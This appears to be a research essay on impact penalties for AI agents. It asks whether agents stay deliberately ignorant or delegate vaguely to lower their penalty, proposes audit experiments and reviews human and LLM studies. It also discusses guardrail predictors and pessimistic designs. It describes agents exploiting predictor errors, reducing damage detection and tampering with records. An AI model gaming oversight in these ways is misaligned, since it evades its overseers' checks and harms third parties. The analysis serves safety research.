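Turner's view is that a terrible model limits an agent's impact. The maintenance agent is a counterexample only if an agent can delegate well while knowing little about the people it delegates to. The theorem in *General agents contain world models* can make this question precise, because it limits how wrong a competent agent's model can be.

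Let $P$ be the true probability that some action leads to some next state. Suppose the agent's chance of achieving any goal with up to $n$ successive steps is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible. The estimate $\hat P$ that one can recover from its behaviour then satisfies

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof relies on offering the agent bets. In the contractor's case, a bet would be a goal that the agent can achieve either by starting with one action and then seeing at most $k$ stripped machines in the next $n$ urgent messages, or by starting with another action and then seeing more than $k$. Its first action shows which outcome it considers more likely, and the value of $k$ at which it switches actions reveals its estimate.

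For $P = 0.30$ and $\delta = 0.1$, an agent that can handle goals of 10 steps has an error of at most 0.23. That rules out the average model's estimate of 0.05 but allows 0.08, far below the 0.27 at which the agent stops delegating. To guarantee an estimate above 0.27, the agent would have to be competent at goals of about 520 steps. The problem is worse for rare reactions: if the probability is 0.02, the 10-step agent may be off by 0.07, so it could treat the reaction as impossible. The paper notes that an agent may not be required to learn some low-probability transitions.

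These figures also assume that the agent is good at goals that mention stripped machines. An agent trained to get parts delivered by Friday has no such goals. The same problem arises in the paper's own example, where a maintenance robot has to repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and alert him. To choose well, the robot must know how likely its own repair is to succeed and how likely it is to find the engineer. But it has achieved its goal once it alerts him, so nothing he does afterwards affects its performance. If the goal also required the machine to be running again, the robot would need to know how often the engineer's repairs succeed, but not whether he took the spare part from somebody else's machine.

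The theorem makes two assumptions that fit people and side effects badly. It assumes that transition probabilities never change, which excludes a contractor who becomes more careless over time. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, so no side effect is irreversible.

Later results weaken other assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* shows that the agent needs to master far fewer goals, each a choice between two sequences of steps. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average over a range of tasks. If the agent can't observe something that matters, such as the contractor's character, it can do well on average only if its memory works like a set of beliefs about what it can't see.

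However, whether the agent must know which kind of contractor it has depends on what counts as performance. If only the part's arrival counts, the message is worth 5 with either kind, so the agent performs perfectly without knowing, and no theorem of this type can show that it must know. If performance includes an accurate penalty, an agent that can't tell the two kinds apart falls short by $3.75 - 2.5 = 1.25$ on average, so it does need the knowledge to perform consistently well. The argument from competence therefore can't show that a coarse penalty is safe, because the agent has a reason to learn the difference only if its penalty is accurate.

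The argument is stronger where careless people are also bad at the job. Suppose a careless contractor often supplies faulty parts, so that sending him the message is worth only 2 before the penalty. With the separate model and an empty file, the message is worth $(2 + 5)/2 = 3.5$ on average, while reading the references still leads to 3.75. The agent now gains 0.25 by looking, in spite of the penalty. In general, if the message to a careless contractor is worth $v$, the agent gains by looking only if

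$$\frac{v + 5}{2} < 3.75, \quad \text{that is, if } v < 2.5$$

This is the point at which the agent would do better to fetch the part even if there were no penalty. Self-interest makes the agent find out about a contractor who would let it down, but not about one who delivers on time in a way that harms another customer.

Greater capability doesn't necessarily help. These theorems show only that the agent has the knowledge, not that it uses it for any particular purpose, and a separate penalty model doesn't improve just because the planner does. A planner that doesn't know that contractors differ has no reason to avoid their references, but it gains one if it learns that half of them are careless and that an empty file adds no penalty.

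## Testing whether an agent avoids finding out

An agent that would score higher by staying ignorant may still look for the facts. To test this, an auditor can offer the agent free information about how another party will react, vary only whether that information can raise the penalty, and count how often the agent takes it in each case.

For the maintenance agent, the information is a new contractor's references. In half of the jobs, the penalty model takes the contractor's file as input, so opening the references can raise the penalty for an urgent message. In the other half, the auditor fixes that penalty at the model's value for an empty file, whether or not the agent opens the references. The references and the way to open them are the same in both halves. If the agent opens them in 80 of 100 jobs when the penalty is fixed but only 20 of 100 when it can change, it is avoiding them because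 of the penalty.

### Ruling out other explanations

A low rate in the jobs with the variable penalty isn't enough by itself. The agent may not care what the references contain, may be saving effort, or may be unable to use them. Each explanation needs its own change to the test:

| Reason for not looking | Change to the test | What the agent does if this is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Looking can no longer raise the penalty | Opens the references more often |
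| Indifference | Looking earns a bonus of 0.1 | Opens them nearly every time |
| Saving effort | Declining takes as many steps as looking | Opens them more often |
| Inability | The file also lists where the part is in stock | Still fails to open or use the file |

The bonus has to be small, such as 0.1, so that an indifferent agent takes it but an agent that loses 1.25 by reading the references turns it down. If the agent learned its habits in training, it needs some practice with each change before the auditor starts counting.

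The auditor should also give the agent the references and check whether its forecast changes. If the forecast for a careless contractor doesn't rise, the agent can't use the information, and its failure to look at the references is weak evidence of avoidance.

Language-model agents sometimes overlook useful information. *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) examines attempts in which agents came across a solution to their task and didn't use it. A language model that classified these attempts found none in which the agent had rejected the solution out of suspicion. On SWE-Bench, a set of programming problems, the agents failed to acknowledge the solution at all in more than 96% of these cases. Agents used solutions more often when they had a larger budget for reasoning, which also suggests that they had overlooked the solutions they didn't use.

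A test that offers the agent either all of the information or none of it can also mislead. *Fishing for Good News*, an economics paper, argues that people who refuse full information may accept part of it, and that people who accept full information would usually prefer only part. An agent might likewise read references one at a time and stop after a favorable one. The auditor would miss this if the agent could only open the whole file or leave it closed.

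### Experiments with people

Brown, Dana and colleagues explain in *Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance* that standard economic models can't meaningfully account for deliberate ignorance. In those models, a person could look at free information privately and process it perfectly, so refusing it is a sign of some factor the models leave out.

Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) tested for such refusals in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* with a version of the dictator game, in which one player decides what both players earn. Option A paid the decider $6 and option B paid $5. When deciders knew that the other player would get $1 under A and $5 under B, 74% chose B.

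In another treatment, there was a 50% chance that the other player's two payoffs were swapped, which would make A better for both players. Deciders could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44% didn't click, and 86% of those chose A. Among those who clicked and learned that A would hurt the other player, only 25% chose it.

Indifference probably doesn't explain all of this. When everyone knew the payoffs, 26% chose A, so about that many may not care what the other player gets. Even if no indifferent player clicked, that would leave 18 of the 44 percentage points unexplained.

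Some deciders may have stayed ignorant because finding out required a click. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, a comment on the earlier paper, replaced the button with two folders that took the same time and effort to open. One revealed the other player's payoffs and the other didn't. Of the 54 students recruited, half were deciders, and 53% of the deciders who had the choice opened the folder that kept them ignorant. When A hurt the other player, the share who chose B fell from 78% with known payoffs to 22% with hidden ones. The sample is small, but effort can't easily explain the result.

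*Motivated Information Acquisition* describes a control that comes even closer to varying only the penalty. One of two options harms another player, and the decider can find out which one for free. The researchers randomly assign deciders to a group in which one option pays them more or a group in which both options pay them the same. People in both groups can be lazy, confused or incurious, so a difference between the groups suggests that the payment is the cause.

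Later work confirms that many people avoid learning how their actions affect others. In *Ignorance by Choice* (2023), a meta-analysis by Vu and co-authors of 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants, 40% avoided this information although it was easily available, and altruistic behaviour was 15.6 percentage points less common than when people received it. *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, a Scientific American article by the same researchers, adds that about 40% of people are altruistic and seek such information out.

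How often people stay ignorant depends heavily on the details of the test. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reviews 14 studies that used Dana and colleagues' game. Of 3,332 participants, 1,492 (45%) stayed ignorant, but the rate in individual studies ranged from 16% to 73%. In one experiment, ignorance was most common when it was the default, less common when people had to choose actively, and least common when the default was to reveal the payoffs. Time pressure made people look less often. Some studies found no effect, and inattention may explain a sizable part of the ignorance that others found. An auditor therefore has to keep the default and the wording the same in every condition, and shouldn't treat any single rate as a fixed trait of the agent.

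### Leaving the dishonest step unstated

People can also avoid responsibility by giving vague instructions. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked people to report ten die rolls that nobody else could see. Each report paid as many cents as the number reported, so it was profitable to lie. In their first study, with 597 participants, some people reported the rolls themselves and others instructed a machine to do it, in one of three ways:

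- People who wrote rules had to state what the machine should report for each of the six numbers.
- People who trained the machine picked one of three sets of example reports, which were honest, partly dishonest or always 6.
- People who set a goal turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

About 95% of participants were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, 75% when they wrote rules, 50% when they picked examples and 15% when they set a goal. A second study with 801 participants, who could choose whether to delegate, gave nearly the same results.

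This is good evidence that people ask for more cheating when they don't have to ask explicitly. It is weaker evidence about ignorance, because participants had no chance to decline information. A separate group could mostly predict what a machine would do after training on each set of examples, so the people who picked a dishonest set probably knew what they were asking for. Köbis and colleagues had also expected more people to delegate when they could do so vaguely, but about half delegated with every method.

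In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About 25% asked for some cheating, close to the share among people who wrote rules, and there was no evidence that they asked for more cheating from machines than from humans. When people asked for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied in 98% of cases and Llama 3.3 in 79%. Human agents refused much more often, even though they earned money by complying.

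The maintenance agent's "whatever it takes" is similar to the dial, since the contractor decides how to get the part. To test whether the agent is being vague to avoid the penalty, an auditor can have it choose between a vague order and a precise one that rules out stripping machines, and vary whether the penalty model can predict what the contractor will do after each. If the agent chooses the vague order more often when the model can't predict this, it is probably trying to avoid the penalty.

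### Why the human results don't settle the question for AI

*Ignorance by Choice* reports evidence that people avoid information to maintain a positive view of themselves. An AI agent under an impact penalty need not have a similar motive. A language model might imitate the habit because it learned from human writing, but showing this would require a separate test.

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) discusses the idea that some people think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. On this view, they are following a rule that requires less of people who don't know, not making excuses. A penalty computed from the agent's own forecast works similarly, because an agent that foresees no harm gets no penalty. The human results are a reason to run the test on AI agents, but they can't replace it.

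### Tests of AI systems

*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) is the closest test so far. Four language models had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a system, for example in healthcare or fraud detection. They earned 100 points if the launch succeeded, lost 150 if the system failed after launch, and got 0 if they cancelled. When a scenario directly offered a named safety report, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and o3 in 48%.

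A smaller experiment with 50 scenarios separated the price of looking from the consequences of knowing. These are the inspection rates in three of its six conditions:

| Model | Free | Free, but with a duty to fix problems and a possible delay or cancellation | 60-point fee, no duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% | 100% | 72% |
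| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 90% | 32% |

The fee had a large effect on every model, so a test for avoidance has to make information free. In the two free conditions, o3's rate of looking fell from 100% to 40% when looking could endanger the launch. It rose to 86% when Tafveez kept the duty to fix problems but removed the threat of cancellation.

Tafveez concludes that the models were mostly protecting their payoff rather than avoiding the duties that come with knowledge, which is evidence against wilful ignorance of the human kind. This is less reassuring for an impact penalty, because the penalty itself reduces payoff. If o3 behaved the same way under a penalty that rises with knowledge, it would often decline to look. But the other three models looked at free evidence nearly every time.

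The models don't seem to have calculated the value of the evidence carefully. If every hidden problem led to a failed launch, free evidence would be worth $150p$ points, where $p$ is the probability of a problem, because the model could cancel the launch instead of losing 150. The evidence would then be worth 15 points at a probability of 10% and 105 at 70%, but raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased no model's inspection rate by more than 21 percentage points. A model that estimates the value of information this roughly may also fail to account for a penalty that it could reduce by not finding out, although training could still teach it to avoid finding out.

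The models' explanations were an unreliable guide to their behaviour. Most described a comparison of expected payoffs, and the language model that sorted the explanations never labelled one as strategic ignorance. But its instructions gave priority to the expected-payoff label, and Tafveez notes that explanations can omit the real cause. For example, presenting the evidence as a report that might exist, instead of as scattered records, changed 48–80% of selected decisions not to look, but the models mentioned this change in only 20–68% of their explanations. An auditor should therefore count the models' choices instead of relying on their stated reasons.

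The experiment has other limits. Tafveez chose some of the 50 scenarios because models had often skipped the evidence in them, so the rates don't describe typical behaviour. Each scenario was also a single prompt that explicitly offered the evidence, whereas an agent at work has to notice that evidence is missing.

Two studies of delegation show behaviour that resembles avoidance but don't establish a motive. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026), an agent in Claude Code, a programming tool, used its tools in an average of 6.3 turns when it read a store of records itself and 3.2 turns when it delegated the reading. The paper hypothesizes that delegating suppressed the agent's checking. A simpler explanation is that the other agent was now doing the reading. Errors were no more common when a strong model delegated to an equally strong one than when it worked alone, so delegation by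 itself did no harm.

*Delegated Misalignment* (2026) studied a situation closer to the vague instructions in the die-roll study. It gave six language models harmful tasks and a subordinate model they could delegate to. The GPT and Gemini models passed on harmful instructions in about 2% of tasks, yet their subordinates fully carried out the harmful task in 37% of tasks for GPT and 29% for Gemini. The models may have foreseen this, or they may have removed the harmful part in good faith and misjudged the subordinate. Asking the models to predict the subordinate's behaviour before they send each instruction would help distinguish these explanations.

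None of these studies used an impact penalty, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether such a penalty makes an agent avoid information about others.

### The smallest experiment that would test an impact penalty

The smallest useful experiment needs two agents that are identical except for the model that computes their penalty. One agent's penalty is computed by its own learned model, and the other's by a fixed, accurate model. The experimenter then compares how well each agent learns to predict a delegate.

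The delegate can be a scripted contractor who strips a machine after 58% of urgent messages. Each episode has two parts:

1. In ten practice jobs, which don't count towards the score, the experimenter sends the urgent message. After each job, the agent has to open one of two files of equal length. The contractor's log shows whether he stripped a machine, and the other file contains only old weather data.
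2. In ten scored jobs, the agent chooses between sending the message and fetching the part. The payoffs are the same as before: 2.5 for fetching, and 5 minus the penalty for the message.

Both agents start every episode with a forecast of 0.02, learned from routine orders, and update it only from the logs they open. Suppose the starting forecast counts as much as one log. After ten logs, the forecast is on average $(0.02 + 5.8)/11 \approx 0.53$, and the agent whose own model computes the penalty nearly always fetches the part, earning about 25 points over the ten scored jobs. If that agent opens only weather files, its forecast stays at 0.02, the message has no penalty, and it earns 50 points.

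The agent with the fixed model receives a penalty of 5.6 for the message whatever it has read, so it should always fetch the part. It has no reason to prefer either file. If it opens the contractor's log half the time, its forecast ends at about 0.49, compared with 0.02 for an agent that avoids the log. The main results to look for are this gap between the forecasts and how often each agent opens the log.

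The practice jobs keep the comparison fair, because without them the agent with the fixed model would rarely message the contractor and would predict him badly for lack of data. The forecast has to change within an episode, because otherwise the training signal wouldn't connect opening a log with the higher penalty that follows. A single pair of agents is weak evidence, since an indifferent agent may settle on one file by chance. If the experimenter trains ten agents with their own models, the probability that all ten settle on the weather file by luck is about one in a thousand.

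Two more controls are easy to add. The experimenter can start the forecast at the correct 0.58, so that the agent gains almost nothing by avoiding the log. An agent that still avoids it has some other reason. The experimenter can also give a trained agent all ten logs and check that its forecast rises to about 0.53. If it does, the agent is able to update its forecast from the logs.

A good enough learner will probably find the extra 25 points, so avoidance in this toy setting would not be surprising. It would be more informative to measure how much training the habit takes to appear, and whether it persists with a new contractor or after the experimenter switches the agent to the accurate penalty. If it persists, the designer of a deployed agent would have to retrain the agent as well as correct the penalty.

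## Changing the penalty so that ignorance does not pay

A designer can remove the motive to stay ignorant by making sure that finding something out never raises the penalty on average. Let $P_0(a)$ be the penalty for action $a$ before the agent learns a fact $X$, and $P_X(a)$ the penalty afterwards. If the task reward doesn't depend on what the agent knows, free information can't lower its expected score as long as, for every action,

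$$\mathbb{E}\big[P_X(a)\big] \le P_0(a)$$

The proof is nearly the same as Good's, except that this inequality replaces the averaging step. The contractor's empty file violates the condition, because filling it raises the average penalty for the urgent message from 0 to 2.8.

### A separate predictor

One remedy is to compute the penalty with a predictor that the agent neither trains nor influences. If the agent's actions don't affect the predictor's information, the penalty doesn't depend on what the agent learns, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. The separate model in the contractor example failed because the agent decided whether the file stayed empty. Suppose instead that the predictor loads every contractor's references automatically. The penalty is then 5.6 for a careless contractor and 0 for a careful one, whatever the agent has read. The agent scores 2.5 if it doesn't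 read the references and 3.75 if it does.

The remedy works less well if the agent knows more than the predictor. Suppose the agent has read the references, but the predictor doesn't have them and forecasts a 0.30 chance of a stripped machine for every contractor. The penalty is then 2.8 for either kind of contractor, so the agent has no reason to avoid the references but also no reason to use them, and it always fetches the part. If the message were worth 6 instead of 5, the agent would send it to both kinds for a score of 3.2, even though an accurate penalty would reduce the score for a careless contractor to 0.4.

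An agent can also exploit the predictor's errors without any extra information. Suppose it drafts ten wordings of the message, each with a true chance of 0.30, and the predictor's estimates scatter around that value with a standard deviation of 0.05. The agent starts to delegate when an estimate falls below 0.27, which happens 27% of the time for a single draft. If the errors are independent, at least one of the ten estimates falls below 0.27 96% of the time, and the agent sends that draft. Basing the penalty for every draft on the average of the ten estimates would cut this to about 3%, but the penalty would no longer reflect any real differences between the wordings.

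When Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit that is developing such a predictor, he said that the AI used as a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In the contractor's case, the guardrail would also need the same references the agent has, however smart it was.

Naiff and Goel suggest a simpler version, a separate classifier trained on people's ratings of impact. The designer would add it after the world model is trained, so that learning about impact doesn't change the world model. Naiff and Goel warn that the agent may learn to manipulate the classifier and exploit its errors.

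*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a much more ambitious design. Its predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given a fixed set of data. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens as a result of its answers, a property called consequence-invariance. The data also separate claims from facts. A reference that praises a contractor would be recorded as "this customer wrote that he is careful", and the predictor would have to explain why the customer wrote it. This should make it harder for an agent to lower its penalty by planting a flattering reference.

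The predictor can then serve as a guardrail, which blocks an action if taking it, rather than abstaining, would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, by more than a threshold. This resembles an impact penalty with an inaction baseline, except that a blocked action stays blocked however high its task reward. The urgent message raises the chance of a stripped machine from 0.02 to 0.30, an increase of 3.04 in log-odds. Going from 0.0001 to 0.002 increases the log-odds by almost the same amount, so the guardrail is much stricter about rare harms than a penalty on the change in probability.

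The central theorem concerns the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would let serious harm through the guardrail:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \cdot R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those with a similar training loss, before training favours any of them. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the factor by which training can increase that share. If the share were one in a million and the factor were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates and training does not reward them.

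This protects against a predictor that systematically hides danger. It does not protect against errors caused by too little data, which account for most of the blind spots in the contractor example. Bengio and colleagues treat whether the data contain enough information to recognise a hazard as a separate question, and they leave open what happens when several predictors interact. New outcomes can enter the data only for a later training run, so if a contractor becomes careless in March, the predictor may still classify them as careful until the next run.

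No finished system exists to test. The paper states what the step that sorts claims from facts must achieve, but gives no complete algorithm for it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents the work as a mathematical framework, and Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* says researchers are still building the AI.

### The most cautious plausible model

A designer can compute the penalty under the worst model of the contractor that still fits the evidence, instead of averaging over the possible models. Before the agent reads the references, the worst model is a careless contractor. The penalty for the message is then 5.6 and delegating scores $-0.6$, so the agent fetches the part instead, which scores 2.5. Reading the references first scores 3.75 on average, because half of the time they rule out the careless model. If learning only rules models out, the highest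 penalty among the remaining models cannot rise, so the condition for free information holds for every possible answer.

The same rule fixes the forklift example, where the manager will either open her storeroom to the agent or bar it from her site. Each model gives a penalty of 4, so the worst case is 4 both before and after a colleague tells the agent which she will do. The agent therefore has no reason to avoid the colleague.

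Taking the absolute value before averaging would also give 4, but it would bring random differences back into the penalty, such as which of two equally quick roads the contractor takes. The designer can avoid this by using the same random draws in both simulations, though the message could still change the contractor's choice of road through chaotic effects.

A cautious agent loses a lot when bad reactions are rare and it has no way to check for them. If only 4% of contractors are careless, an accurate penalty for messaging an unknown one is $0.04 \times 5.6 \approx 0.22$, which leaves the message worth 4.78. The cautious agent still fetches the part, which is worth only 2.5, so it gives up 2.28 on every job.

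Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, worked out the theory for an idealized agent. The agent ranks its world models by probability and keeps the most probable ones, stopping once their combined probability exceeds $\beta$. It then finds each plan's lowest expected reward across those models and chooses the plan for which this is highest.

The cut-off at $\beta$ can again give the agent a reason to stay ignorant. If $\beta = 0.95$ and 4% of contractors are careless, the careful model alone holds 96% of the belief, so the careless one drops out. The message then scores 5. If the agent read the references, it would find a careless contractor 4% of the time and fetch the part instead, for an average of 4.9, which is 0.1 less than it scores without reading them. With $\beta = 0.97$ both models stay in, and reading the references raises the agent's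 average score by $4.9 - 2.5 = 2.4$.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before, even if nobody told it that the event is bad. For any such event $E$, imagine a world model that agrees with the true world until $E$ happens and then gives no reward ever again. No observation can count against this model more than against the true one while $E$ hasn't happened. If $\beta$ is high enough, the model stays in the set, and any plan that causes $E$ at the next step has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either chooses something else or hands the decision to a mentor, who may be a person. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

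$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)}$$

where $w(\mu)$ is the probability that the agent first gave to the true world, and $c_E$ is the imagined model's initial probability as a fraction of that. If $w(\mu) = 0.001$ and $c_E = 0.01$, a guarantee of 99% requires $\beta = 0.9999999$. The guarantee also ends once the event has a precedent, and contractors already strip machines in 2% of cases without any message.

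The theorem requires the true world to be among the agent's models. This is a mild assumption for an ideal agent that considers a vast class of computable worlds, but Cohen and Hutter offer no practical algorithm for a powerful agent of this kind. A real designer might have five models trained on the same records. If all five leave out the contractor's reaction, the highest of their penalties is still 0. If they predict stripped machines but not that he might drive through the night and crash, the penalty covers the crash only by luck.

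A bound by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, has the same weakness. They consider theories of how the world works and keep each one that holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all more probable theories. Let $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$ be that set, $\tau^*$ the true theory and $H$ the harm. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the initial probability of $\tau^*$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the following holds at every time step:

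$$P(H \mid \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha} P(H \mid \tau)$$

The true theory stays in the set, so the most cautious theory in it can't underestimate the harm. The bound doesn't apply if the true theory started with a probability of zero.

Bengio and colleagues tested this with a guardrail on an agent that chooses among ten options. A reward above a certain level sets off an explosion that ends the episode. Over 10,000 episodes for each setting, a very small $\alpha$ made the guardrail reject nearly everything, so the agent rarely died but collected little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent died often. With intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that simply averaged over the theories, so the extra caution showed no clear advantage. The true theory was always among the candidates and nobody else acted in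 the environment, so the test doesn't show how either guardrail handles a blind spot about people.

They also list as an open problem how to ensure that the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimate. The agent with ten wordings would be a mild example of this problem.

### A default charge for unpredictable people

An agent may be able to detect that its model can't predict someone, for instance because the model has no records of him. The designer can then set a default penalty $d$ for any action that influences such a person. If the agent hasn't read the references, the urgent message scores $5 - d$. Reading them first is still worth 3.75, so the agent does that if $d > 1.25$. If there are no references to read, the agent fetches the part instead only if $d > 2.5$.

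But the same charge applies to everything else the agent says to strangers. Suppose that for every urgent message to an unknown contractor, it sends 39 harmless ones worth 0.2 each, such as a question about opening hours. With $d = 3$, every ordinary message scores $-2.8$, so the agent sends none of them and gives up 7.8 in total. A charge equal to the average harm, $2.8/40 = 0.07$, would permit them but would hardly affect the urgent one. No single charge works, because it would have to be above 1.25 to deter the urgent message and below 0.2 to permit the question. The designer needs different defaults for different kinds of message, and therefore some idea of which kinds are risky.

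A default penalty can also prevent the learning it is meant to encourage. The agent may have to ask the contractor how he would get the part, but asking also influences an unpredictable person, so it incurs the penalty. Exempting questions would help, but some questions are also suggestions, such as "Couldn't you take one from another machine?"

The agent can also avoid the penalty by making people predictable. This gives it a new motive for clinginess, because a contractor who can do only one thing is easy to predict. And if the agent's own model is used to judge who is unpredictable, training on the penalized score can make that model overconfident. Counting the agent's past dealings with each person would be a cruder test of predictability, but harder to manipulate. It would still miss a familiar contractor whose behavior the model predicts confidently but wrongly.

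Naiff and Goel propose a similarly broad rule for disagreements about impact: treat an act as impactful if it is impactful to any human. If two people judge the impact to be $d_A$ and $d_B$, the penalty uses $\max(d_A, d_B)$. Naiff and Goel expect people to agree more about what counts as a big change than about whether the change is good. The rule is safe because one person's view is enough to make an act count as impactful, but this also makes it restrictive, since in a large office almost every act matters to someone.

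No published study seems to have tested a default penalty for influencing unpredictable people. The closest support for the worry about cooperation comes from Lindner and colleagues, who argue that a penalty can stop an agent from doing anything useful if it is already large for ordinary actions.

### Charging for what actually happened

A penalty for observed damage can account for reactions that every model leaves out, but it still needs an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Contractors strip machines in 2% of cases without a message and 30% with one, so about one in 15 of the machines stripped after a message would have been stripped without it. A penalty of $10 \times 14/15 \approx 9.33$ for each stripped machine gives the right average of 2.8.

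But somebody has to notice the damage. If the operator detects a share $q$ of it, the agent expects to pay $2.8q$ for the message, and delegating beats fetching as long as

$$5 - 2.8q > 2.5, \quad \text{that is, if } q < 0.89$$

Detection also determines whether the references are worth reading:

| Share detected | Best score without references | Expected score with references | Value of information |
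|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.16 | 4.16 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 3.32 | 3.75 | +0.43 |
| 0.9 | 2.50 | 3.75 | +1.25 |

The value of finding out whether the contractor is careless is never negative, because the penalty doesn't depend on what the agent knew. But when the detection rate is below about 0.45, the agent sends the message even if it knows the contractor is careless, so it has no reason to find out.

The usual correction is to multiply the penalty by $1/q$, where $q$ is the share of damage the operator detects. If the operator detects half of the damage and doubles the penalty, the expected penalty is again 2.8. This requires knowing $q$. With an estimate $\hat q$, the expected penalty is $2.8q/\hat q$, which is too low to deter the agent once $\hat q$ exceeds $1.12q$. If $q$ is 0.50, an estimate of 0.57 is too high. An auditor could estimate $q$ by stripping 100 machines on purpose and counting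 how many cases the operator detects from the records, but the standard error would be 0.05, nearly as large as the 0.06 margin.

The agent may also be able to lower $q$ by choosing contractors in places where nobody checks, or by delegating through several intermediaries. Multiplying the charge increases what the agent gains from this. Lowering detection from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces the expected charge per message by 0.28 with the plain charge and by 0.56 with the doubled charge. This is another reason to keep the records where the agent can't change them.

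Bengio and colleagues analyse a form of this problem in a 2024 paper. In one theory, "harm" means that damage occurred, and in another it means that damage was recorded. The two fit the data equally well while the records are correct, so more data can't settle which is right. If somebody falsifies the records, the new data even fit the wrong theory better. But a cautious guardrail can keep considering both theories. If the theory about real damage also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt at it.

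The SafeLife experiments come closest to a test, since they penalized the agent for changed cells as they appeared. But the program detected every change, and no other agents took part. A useful next experiment would hide a known share of the effects from the scorer and see at what point the agent stops trying to predict them.

### Asking first

The agent can also ask a person before it delegates. Suppose the operator knows which contractors are careless, and asking lowers the agent's score by $k$. The agent scores $3.75 - k$ by asking. If the penalty is 0 until somebody fills the contractor's file, the agent scores 5 by not asking, so it has the same reason to avoid the operator as to avoid the references. Asking therefore has to be compulsory, or the penalty has to be set for the worst case until an answer arrives. With the worst-case penalty, the agent asks whenever $k$ is below 1.25.

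A request for approval has to include the agent's exact message, because an operator who reads only "May I order the part?" can't object to the words "whatever it takes" in that message. People also get tired of such requests. Lindner and colleagues point to work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh in which an agent asks an overseer the most informative questions to learn which features of its environment it may change. This reduces the number of questions, but the agent can ask only about features that it represents. If its model has no variable for other customers' machines, it won't ask about them.

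When the agent asks for help in Cohen and Hutter's design, the mentor chooses the action instead of approving one. To decide whether to ask, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to how probable it thinks they are. It asks if, under these models, the mentor's way of acting is worth more than the agent's own plan is worth in the worst case, by a randomly chosen margin. In the limit, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and the probability of asking falls to zero, but there is no guarantee of how soon.

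They give a good reason for this arrangement, which is that a mentor may not recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if he would never take those actions himself. For example, an experienced dispatcher who has always ordered parts politely might still approve an urgent message without thinking of the machine next door.

### Scoring effects on other people's goals

An agent can score what happens to others by their own goals instead of by its own abilities. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, give the agent a probability $P(V)$ for each possible value function $V$ of the others around it. When it finishes its task in state $s'$, they add to its reward

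$$\gamma\, \alpha_2 \sum_V P(V)\, V(s')$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\alpha_2$ is a "caring coefficient" that sets how much the others count. The sum rewards help as well as penalising harm. To discourage only harm, they replace $V(s')$ with $\min(V(s'), V(s_0))$, so that the agent gains nothing by leaving others better off than in the starting state $s_0$. A third version uses the worst $V$ that has a positive probability.

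This would fix AUP's mistake of treating the scheduling agent's lock on project roles as harmless, because a score that includes the colleague's value function reflects that she can no longer leave.

In one experiment, two agents each had to make a box in a workshop with a single key, and paid 1 for every step. The second agent followed a fixed routine. These are the rewards after training:

| Caring coefficient | First agent | Second agent | Total |
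|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the first agent gave almost no weight to the second agent's interests, it walked out with the key. With slightly more weight, it took one extra step to return the key, which saved the second agent 90 steps. With a weight above 1, it let the second agent go first. This is good evidence that a small weight on others can prevent a large side effect when the agent knows what they want.

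A large weight can itself cause side effects. In another example, an agent with a caring coefficient of 10 for a garden's owner gave up 50 in reward to build a fence around the garden. In this case of clinginess on the owner's behalf, the fence kept a third agent off the shortest path, although the builder cared about that agent too.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume the probabilities over value functions are available and don't address how to get them. Different people's values may also be on different scales. In some cases the agent can gain by never finishing, because the penalty applies only when it finishes.

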